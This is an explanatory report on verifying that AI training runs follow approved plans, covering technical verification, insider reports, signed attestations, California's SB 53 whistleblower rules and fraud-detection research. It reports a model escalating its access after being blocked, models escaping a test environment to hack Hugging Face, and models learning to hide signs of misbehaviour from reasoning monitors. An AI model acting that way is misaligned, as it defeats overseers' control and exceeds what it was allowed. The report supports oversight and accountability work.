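# Insider reports and signed statements as evidence of how an AI model was trained

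## What a reviewer must confirm after a training run, and who could know

Training conformity is the match between a finished AI training run and the plan that a reviewer approved before it started. The reviewer could be a government agency, an outside auditor or a safety board within the company. The plan could limit the computing power, data and training methods used, and require the developer to stop at agreed points for tests. After the run, the reviewer has two broad ways to learn whether the developer kept to the plan. Technical verification means checking a claim about training using logs, hardware, model weights (the numbers that make up the model) or re-run computation, without relying on anyone's word. The reviewer can instead rely on people, chiefly employees who report a departure from the plan and executives who sign statements that there was none.

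This kind of approval is still mostly a proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training and put evaluators inside AI companies. A government with that power would also have to find out whether the developers it allowed to proceed did what they had proposed.

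### The stages of a training run

A large language model starts as a set of random weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds it text in batches, and at every step the model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is a number that grows as the model gives the true next token less probability. An optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, then shifts them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write a run as many repetitions of one step, which in slightly simplified form is

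θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; xₜ), ηₜ, sₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, xₜ for the batch of data, L for the loss, ηₜ for the size of the adjustment and sₜ for the optimizer's running memory of earlier steps. Anyone with a true record of those quantities could redo the arithmetic and see whether it comes out the same.

Fine-tuning repeats the step on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically prompts with good answers, and counts only the answer towards the loss. In reinforcement learning, the developer builds environments with tasks for the model, such as fixing a program or filling in a spreadsheet. Code or a second model scores each attempt, and the optimizer uses this score, called the reward, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Current models generally write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer, so the record of an attempt (an episode)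 usually contains reasoning as well as a result. Throughout the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to recover from crashes and to test the model early.

Training runs also change while they are under way. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes several training environments that the company added after a pilot among its own staff. These environments penalised behaviour such as taking access rights that nobody had granted. Adding them was a safety measure, but it would also have departed from a plan that fixed the list of environments in advance.

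### An example run with five terms

Take an invented developer that wins approval for a run on these terms:

1. The run uses at most 5 × 10²⁶ computing operations.
2. The training data contain no virology papers.
3. No reward depends on the model's written reasoning.
4. Training pauses at two named checkpoints while staff test for dangerous capabilities.
5. No reinforcement learning takes place on hacking tasks, meaning tasks that involve breaking into computer systems.

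The compute cap probably has the most witnesses. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per weight for every token, so a model with a trillion weights and 80 trillion tokens of text needs about 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations. That leaves 2 × 10²⁵ of a 5 × 10²⁶ cap for everything afterwards. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at two-fifths of their top speed would use up the whole cap in about 145 days. A ten percent overrun would take another two weeks and show up in chip-hours, invoices and electricity use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and counts cloud providers' billing and usage records among those that regulators could use now, though one provider's records miss whatever the developer did elsewhere or on its own machines. Infrastructure engineers, finance staff and people at the cloud company would know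 of an overrun, but they might disagree about whether the cap covers abandoned attempts or the computing used to generate training text with another model.

Virology papers would leave a much fainter trace. A hundred thousand of them at 10,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, one part in 80,000 of the text in the example. The evidence is in the list of data sources, the filter's code and settings, and the stored data, all of which belong to the data team. A breach can happen without anyone deciding to include the papers. A filter that blocks journal sites may let through the same paper from a university archive, or a summary that another model wrote, and the data team wouldn't notice unless someone searched the finished collection.

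The ban on rewarding a model's reasoning keeps that reasoning useful as evidence. Developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, and a model whose reward depends on how its reasoning looks can learn to leave those signs out. A breach of the ban is visible in the reward code and in logs of the text that the code received. The engineer who built the environment could notice it, and so could anyone who opened those logs and knew what they should not contain. On a run with hundreds of environments, that may be very few people.

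A skipped pause is easier to spot, since the step counter and the electricity meter keep moving when they should have stopped. It is harder to spot a pause that lasts hours when the tests needed days, or a second copy of the run that continues elsewhere. Engineers on shift would probably notice either, and the testing team would know how long it had and which checkpoint it received. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that accompanies the model's release, lists one such test, a virology protocol uplift trial. An uplift trial compares how well people do at a task with and without the model's help. Managers have a motive to resume training early because trials with human participants are slow and idle chips are expensive. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost nearly five million dollars a day.

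A reviewer can check the ban on hacking tasks against the register of environments and the episode logs, which the reinforcement learning team keeps. Everyone on that team would recognize a set of break-in exercises. It is harder to notice a coding environment that nobody thinks of as a hacking task but that still rewards the model when it gets around an access restriction. Anthropic saw something close to this while monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview, when the model escalated its access within the environment after being blocked.

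### The present limits of technical verification

The developer holds most of these logs and could edit them. A reviewer who wants proof therefore needs records that the developer cannot forge.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways for rival states to check each other's AI work. The technical options are security features inside AI chips, taps on the network that links the chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. In July 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues judged that states could probably evade all of these until there was substantial progress in research and engineering. That judgment may be a little too pessimistic for the example run, because a company is less able to evade its own regulator than a state is to evade a rival.

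*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) makes real progress on replay. In its system, the trainer's machines write a signed record of every step, with compact fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. The system then re-runs a random sample of steps and compares the results. If it re-runs one percent of them, it has a 1 percent chance of catching a single altered step, but about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one of 300. A verifier can also check whether a given text was in the training data or absent from it, which is very close to the second term of the example plan. Training a model with two billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long with the record as without it.

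The largest model Liu and Sharma tested had two billion weights, one five-hundredth as many as the example model. They also assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter the program that signs the record, although it runs on the trainer's own machines. A fingerprint search finds only exact text, so it would presumably miss a paraphrased virology paper. In reinforcement learning, the record would seem to show which reward the optimizer used but not what the reward code had read. *OVIG* (2026) also relies on replaying random stretches of training. It assumes that the model's owner publishes the full specification and wants to check a hired contractor, but in the example run the owner is under review.

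Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the trainer's machines. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a computation gave the stated result without seeing the private data behind it, but proving training this way takes a great deal of computation. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image-recognition network, and they say that proving the full process for large language models would take a prohibitive amount of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) treats fine-tuning as the natural starting point, because some forms of it change only a small add-on and leave the large base model fixed. Liang and colleagues prove only how a checkpoint scores on material that the auditor picks after the developer has locked in the weights. Such a proof could show that the example model does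 badly on virology questions, but not that it had never trained on virology papers.

Hardware-based verification is further behind. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a device that would fingerprint everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the originals. They provide a design and a cost estimate, but leave to others the problem of judging whether declared work followed the rules. Ansari lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training as mechanisms that still need research, and found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures. The top levels of the four-level assurance scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) are, in a phrase Ansari quotes, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

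Physical access can make up for some of this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect most verification methods to need years of research but note that inspectors inside a data centre can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors can count chips, but they would need to know where to look to find the wording of a reward function or the contents of a data filter, and the people who know that are mostly employees.

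### What people can be wrong about

Personnel-based verification means checking compliance through the people involved, by reporting programmes, interviews or intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart think reporting programmes and interviews are likely to be effective across a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues agree that personnel-based methods need the least preparation but call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Judging from the example run, it also depends on whether anyone noticed the problem. Scher and Thiergart's optimism seems reasonable for a large compute overrun, but much less so for a fault in one reward function among hundreds.

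After a training run has ended, the two most important kinds of evidence from people are insider reports and attestations. In an insider report, someone with inside knowledge discloses that a rule, plan or public statement was not followed. This person is usually close to the work and chooses whether and when to speak. An attestation is a signed statement that something is true, made here at the reviewer's request. The signer is often an executive who has never opened the reward code and relies on what subordinates say.

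Someone who signs a false attestation may be lying about a run they know broke the plan, may be honestly mistaken because they relied on something like a report from the data team, or may never have asked whether the run followed the plan. Insider reports can be false for the same reasons. For example, an engineer who finds reasoning text in a reward log may report a breach when the system stored the text but never scored it. Silence from the staff may mean that there was no breach, that they are hiding one, or that nobody knows.

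One real case of an honest mistake comes from Anthropic, whose practice was to keep reasoning out of the reward, with a declared exception for filters on some fine-tuning data. In April 2026 the company disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected environments covered office tasks, the use of graphical interfaces and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

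*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that the failure occurred because many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all. The post describes this explanation as speculative. It adds that reading 100 random reward inputs would likely have caught the fault. The arithmetic supports this, provided the reader knew what to look for. If 8 percent of the inputs were affected, the chance that all 100 would look clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But a separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, and the same check would have missed it at least 99 times in 100.

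An employee hotline could not have caught the larger error while nobody had noticed it. If an executive had signed the third term of the example plan for Sonnet 4.6 during that time, the statement would have been false even though the executive believed it. Penalties for knowingly false statements mainly deter lies, because people who believe what they sign have no reason to fear them. They can still reduce ignorance, and even mistakes, somewhat if the prospect of signing leads a nervous executive to order the 100-sample check first.

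### Unsworn, certified and sworn statements

Under US law, the legal weight of a signed statement depends on its form. A false unsworn statement, such as one in a blog post or a system card, carries no penalty in itself, though it may amount to fraud on investors or deception of customers. Statements to the federal government are an exception. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a federal matter faces up to five years in prison, even if the statement was not made under oath.

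A certification is an attestation that a law or contract requires from a named person or organisation. The law or contract determines who signs, the wording and the penalty. The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" protects a signer who made no inquiry, unless the text also requires the signer to declare that they made one.

A sworn statement is made under oath or under penalty of perjury. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1746, a written declaration with the words "under penalty of perjury" can replace an oath wherever a federal law or rule requires or permits a sworn statement. Where no such rule applies, a private auditor could probably get a declaration with those words, but the perjury penalty would probably not attach to it. The general perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1621, punishes a person who willfully states a material matter that they do not believe to be true, with up to five years in prison. The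 maximum is the same for an unsworn lie to a federal agency, so an oath adds less to the threat of punishment than its formality suggests. Because perjury depends on what the person believes, the sincere executive in the Sonnet 4.6 example would not have committed it.

Perjury also doesn't cover every deception. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a film producer at a bankruptcy hearing was asked whether he had ever held Swiss bank accounts, and he replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he left out that he had held one himself. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction and held that the questioner was responsible for getting a specific answer. An executive could likewise swear that the example developer "did not train on virology journals" when it had trained on the same papers from a preprint server.

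## California's SB 53 and its channels for AI employees

An engineer who sees the example developer break one of its five terms has to decide whether to tell anyone, and the legal risk depends on where the engineer works and what went wrong. California's main law on the subject is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The act has no procedure for approving training runs, so under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an employee can report a departure from an approved plan only if it also violates one of the act's duties or creates a sufficiently grave danger.

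The act applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Many of the act's duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The example developer, with a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, is a frontier developer. It is very likely a large one too, since the run would cost about $700 million at two dollars per chip-hour.

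In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers and OpenAI as the only large one. That list is now out of date. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and the act counts affiliates' revenue when determining which developers are large. Anthropic named itself among the developers the bill would govern, in a letter printed in the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Companies rarely publish compute figures, but training the leading models of late 2026 almost certainly took more than 10²⁶ operations, so Anthropic, Google and Meta are probably all large frontier developers by now.

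### What an employee may report

Each large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds that trigger concern, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, and the risks of using models inside the company. An employee can report a company for breaking its framework, omitting the transparency report required with a new model, failing to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or making certain false statements. Employees with safety responsibilities can also report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

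A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

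Of the example breaches, the skipped pause is perhaps the most likely to qualify. If the developer's framework commits it to testing for dangerous capabilities at set points during training, skipping those tests violates the act. If the framework requires tests only before release, skipping the pause breaks the plan but not the framework. The developer can also change the framework and take up to 30 days to publish the new version, so an engineer who checks the company's website may find an outdated one. A second chance to report comes at release, possibly months after the skipped pause, when the transparency report must summarise the company's risk assessments. If that summary describes tests at both checkpoints and only one took place, it is false.

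The virology papers are a harder case. If the framework names data filtering as a safeguard against biological weapons, a failed filter could count as a breach, and the engineer would not need to show that anyone is in danger. Otherwise the engineer has to rely on catastrophic risk, and the definition of that term excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, such as published papers. The committee's analysis contrasts a search engine, which can find facts about deadly pathogens, with a model that can combine those facts and guide someone through making a pathogen. To show that kind of danger, a data engineer would need results like those of an uplift trial, which the testing team has.

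The definition also fits the ban on hacking tasks poorly. As LawAI points out, it covers a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own but not one that a person directs, however large. The act fits a compute overrun even less well, because none of the ten topics concerns the total size of a training run. If the approval came from a law, as Amodei proposes, exceeding the cap would probably be illegal, and employees could report it under California's general whistleblower law. If the approval came from a private auditor, they probably couldn't.

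### False statements and the good-faith exception

Whether an employee can report a breach of the ban on rewarding the model's reasoning depends mostly on what the developer has told others. SB 53 forbids every frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also forbids a large frontier developer to make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. Suppose the example developer wrote in its system card that it kept reasoning out of the reward so that staff could rely on the reasoning to detect a model evading control. If reward code did read the reasoning, an engineer could report the statement. The rule covers private statements too, so a false attestation to the reviewer might also break it.

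SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. With an error like the one Anthropic disclosed in April 2026, a company that believed its statement would meet the first condition. Meeting the second might depend on whether anyone had checked for the error, for instance by reading 100 random reward inputs, as Redwood Research suggested.

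An internal report weakens a company's defence that it made a false statement in good faith. Once an engineer has told managers that the model's reasoning reached the reward code, they can hardly repeat the company's earlier denial without investigating. A reviewer who receives an attestation could therefore ask whether any employee had raised the issue before it was signed, and require the signer to answer.

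### Who has protection

SB 53 gives its own protections to covered employees, defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical ...". Other employees rely on the general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which protects workers in any industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. SB 53 leaves that section in place and confirms that it covers reports of violations of the act.

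| Person reporting | Violation of SB 53, such as a broken framework | Catastrophic danger with no violation of law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Protected by SB 53 |
| Other employee | Protected by section 1102.5 | Not protected by either |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected by either | Not protected by either |

A tester who runs the example developer's capability trials is presumably a covered employee, but the engineer who maintains the data filter may not be. LawAI considers it likely that most staff whose work relates to safety qualify, but a court could restrict "covered employee" to the safety team, or even to the part of it that handles catastrophic risk. A company can satisfy the act's notice rule by writing to each covered employee once a year, which would at least let an engineer find out whether the employer considers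 them covered.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a developer's breach of its framework or a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt. The law uses critical safety incidents to define which employees are covered, and three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The San Francisco Public Press seems to have misread that requirement when it concluded, in an investigation of the bill's final weeks, that SB 53 protects employees only after harm has occurred, apart from those who predict a catastrophe.

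SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude contractors, which leaves a gap because developers often hire outside firms to test their models. Some of the people who know how long a pause lasted, or which checkpoint arrived for testing, may therefore not be covered. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a non-disclosure agreement can stop an outside evaluator from taking an ignored warning to a regulator or even to the developer's board. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to depend on an untested argument for their protection.

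### How much an employee must know, and whom to tell

An employee is protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the report shows a violation or a catastrophic danger. The belief can be mistaken, so an engineer who confuses stored reasoning text with scored text has probably met the standard. A reviewer should expect some protected reports to be wrong. A step counter that kept moving during the pause would almost certainly be enough to meet the standard, but a rumour from another team that the pause was too short might not be.

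Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously, and employees need only believe the information in good faith to use it. LawAI points out that an employee could properly report a rumour through this process, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the employer retaliates, because the claim requires reasonable cause.

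The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in that report. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a complaint, and directors who have seen one can't later claim they didn't know about it. But the act doesn't define a "reasonable" process. LawAI notes that a company might give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, and that nothing explicitly forbids the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. That would be easy if only three engineers knew which inputs the reward code used.

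Outside the company, a covered employee can report to the Attorney General or "a federal authority". In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) doubts whether "a federal authority" includes a member of Congress and notes that the text doesn't specify whether "the Attorney General" is California's or the federal one. The doubt about Congress is reasonable, but the ambiguity about the Attorney General matters less because covered employees may use the hotline that California's Attorney General already runs. According to the committee's summary of existing law, officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review of the call. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from public records requests. LawAI's complaint that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore too strong.

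The act protects a covered employee who reports to a reviewer that is a federal agency. It probably also protects reports to a safety board within the company, provided that the board's members have authority over the employee or are covered employees with the power to investigate. It doesn't list private auditors among the protected recipients. The Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the act doesn't mention auditors there either. A private auditor could therefore hear nothing about a breach that an engineer had already reported to the state.

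### Retaliation suits and penalties

Suppose the engineer reports the skipped pause and is dismissed three weeks later. In court, the engineer must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

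This shift matters because employers seldom give retaliation as the reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) observes that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that colleagues draw their own conclusions. The executive's concerns, which included child safety, don't seem to be the kind SB 53 protects.

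A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and must consider whether refusing it would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. A successful plaintiff can recover lawyers' fees, but commentators disagree about damages. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog, describes relief as limited to injunctions and fees, whereas LawAI expects damages to be available. The act preserves remedies under other laws, so an employee who reports a violation can probably also sue under section 1102.5. Employees who report a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken are most at risk, because section 1102.5 doesn't cover their reports.

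The fines are small for the industry. A large frontier developer that violates its framework or makes a false statement the act forbids faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk also violates the act, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. For retaliation, LawAI puts the maximum state fine at $10,000 per violation. The example developer loses about $200,000 each hour its 100,000 chips sit idle, so a $1 million fine equals five hours of delay and a $10,000 fine equals three minutes. No executive has to sign the framework or the transparency report, and the civil penalty falls on the company.

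### The dispute over the final text

Events at OpenAI in 2024 created much of the demand for a law of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although nearly $2 million of his vested equity was at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements, and to whistleblower laws that protected only reports of illegal conduct when many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, told a Senate committee that September that departing staff stood to lose all their equity if they refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, and that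 it also barred them from disclosing its existence.

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. But the Public Press notes that the act does not address threats to take back an employee's equity. The act also does not mention former employees or protect anyone who goes to the press.

After vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, whose early drafts required certifications under penalty of perjury, Newsom convened an expert group to study the subject. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observed that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of risks than SB 53 covers. SB 53 partly solves the problem differently, by making it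 unlawful for a large developer to break its published framework.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier analysis by the same Assembly committee describes protections for contractors as well as employees. By 11 September 2025, legislators had removed the protections for contractors, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, added the good-faith exception for false statements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also narrowed the definitions of some kinds of critical safety incident to cover only events that cause actual harm.

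The narrower text disappointed several early supporters. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a danger was large enough to report. Luskin argues that the thresholds will discourage people with reasonable concerns and make any lawsuit long and expensive. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the text, saying that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that the developers' worries about trade secrets deserved weight. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that existing law was enough. They wanted a clear rule for what employees could report, because researchers working on new technology often disagree about what is dangerous.

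The critics are right about the threshold, but it applies only to reports of danger. An employee who reports that a developer broke its framework doesn't have to predict more than 50 casualties. The trade-secret argument also seems weak as a reason to exclude contractors, because SB 53 protects reports to managers, colleagues who can investigate, the Attorney General and federal authorities, not leaks to competitors or newspapers. The Chamber has a better point about uncertainty, since two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether a small amount of virology text creates a substantial danger.

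Removing the audits may have done more harm than narrowing the protections. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that without systematic checks on compliance, enforcement must rely on press reports, employee tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Ganz and Koch likewise object that the act relies on individual employees to risk their careers by reporting specific dangers that it doesn't require companies to disclose.

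### Use and enforcement in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. Nolan (2026) reported in February that the group had accused OpenAI of violating the act by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of the company's own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. A vague safety framework also makes it harder for an employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

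That summer, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law's final text, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

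Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story, reports that he said he was watching the industry's compliance with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights laws, a list that does not include SB 53.

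His office has at least been preparing to handle technical complaints. In February 2026 Bonta described an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" that would increase the office's in-house expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). But Ganz and Koch cite a survey of staff at frontier AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, conducted the survey.

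The number of employees who have used SB 53's channels is not yet public. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual anonymized, aggregated summary of the reports the office has reviewed. The summary need only cover reports from covered employees under SB 53, so it may omit reports from a data engineer who used section 1102.5 or from anyone who reported only inside the company. A low number of reports would be weak evidence that developers had followed their frameworks, and even weaker evidence that any particular training run had followed its plan.

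California is still at an early stage of implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, treats how much detail a framework needs as one of the choices the state still has to make. That choice matters to the example engineer, who can report a skipped pause as a violation only if the framework specifically commits the company to pausing.

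Legislators have also taken up audits again. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes new state laws that set standards for third-party audits of AI. On 7 December 2026, Assembly privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, welcomed as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. According to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026), lawmakers want independent safety auditors to work inside the companies building the most advanced models. Engineers could talk to these auditors on site, but they would need protection for doing so.

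### The European channel and the federal bill

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblowing channel in late 2025. The channel takes reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to document the computing power, training methods and data behind each general-purpose model. An engineer who knew that a developer had left a compute overrun out of those documents could therefore report the omission to the AI Office, even if SB 53 did not cover it. Ganz and Koch thought that American insiders might use the channel if they found no expert office at home.

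The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, also protects contractors and, under some conditions, people who go public. It probably wouldn't help an engineer dismissed in San Francisco much, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among those a covered employee may report to.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. It would also void agreements that send whistleblower disputes to private arbitration. Luskin says SB 53 permits such agreements. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with protection for contractors as well as employees. A bipartisan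 draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August.

Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a government agency, and they find it unclear whether current law would have protected that person. Under SB 53, protection would depend on the employee's job and on whether the expected damage was high enough or the company had broken its framework. Under Grassley's bill, the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific. The bill would also protect an engineer who reported that the example developer had skipped a safety test its framework never promised, if the engineer could explain what danger the missing test left unchecked. It would not cover a report of a compute overrun with no evident danger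 unless the overrun broke a law.

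## What is known about employees who report wrongdoing

SB 53 and the proposed federal bill make reporting less risky for employees, but a reviewer also needs to know how often employees who see a violation report it. Nobody has measured this at AI companies. The best evidence comes from corporate fraud, where researchers have traced who first exposed each case and estimated how many cases nobody exposed.

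### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) studied who exposed the large American frauds of 1996 to 2004. They started with 2,171 class actions, which are suits on behalf of all of a company's shareholders, and kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They dropped suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, since these were probably frivolous, and a few other kinds that didn't fit. That left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. The frauds are only alleged, because companies nearly always settle such suits without admitting anything.

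For each case, the researchers read roughly 800 news articles to identify who started the process that exposed the wrongdoing. This was often not the person the press later celebrated. The researchers credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower.

Companies disclosed roughly a third of the 216 frauds themselves, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 percent of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, and auditors 10.5 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices such fraud, exposed 7 percent. Employees' true share may be higher, because insiders who never came forward may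 have tipped off some of the journalists, but the count includes only 27 employee cases, one in eight of all the frauds.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about cases they have worked on, and usually finds that tips are the most common way frauds come to light. Many of those tips come from employees. Most of the cases involved people stealing from their own employer, so an employee who reported one was usually helping the company. A case in which a training team hid a breach from its managers would be similar. If the managers ordered the breach, the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied are a closer match.

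### The frauds that nobody finds

A count of exposed frauds can't show how many stayed hidden. The missing quantity is the detection likelihood, the chance that a fraud comes to light given that it happened:

P(fraud) = P(fraud and caught) / P(caught | fraud)

Researchers can observe only the numerator of the fraction. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated the denominator using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large listed US companies used Andersen in 2001. After the Enron scandal broke, they had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine their books closely. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for fraud among Andersen's other clients.

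The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, and counted frauds that came to light between the end of November 2001 and the end of 2003. They included only frauds that had begun before that period, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups and that the scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. If both assumptions hold, dividing the rate of exposed fraud among the other companies by the rate among the former Andersen clients gives the normal likelihood of detection.

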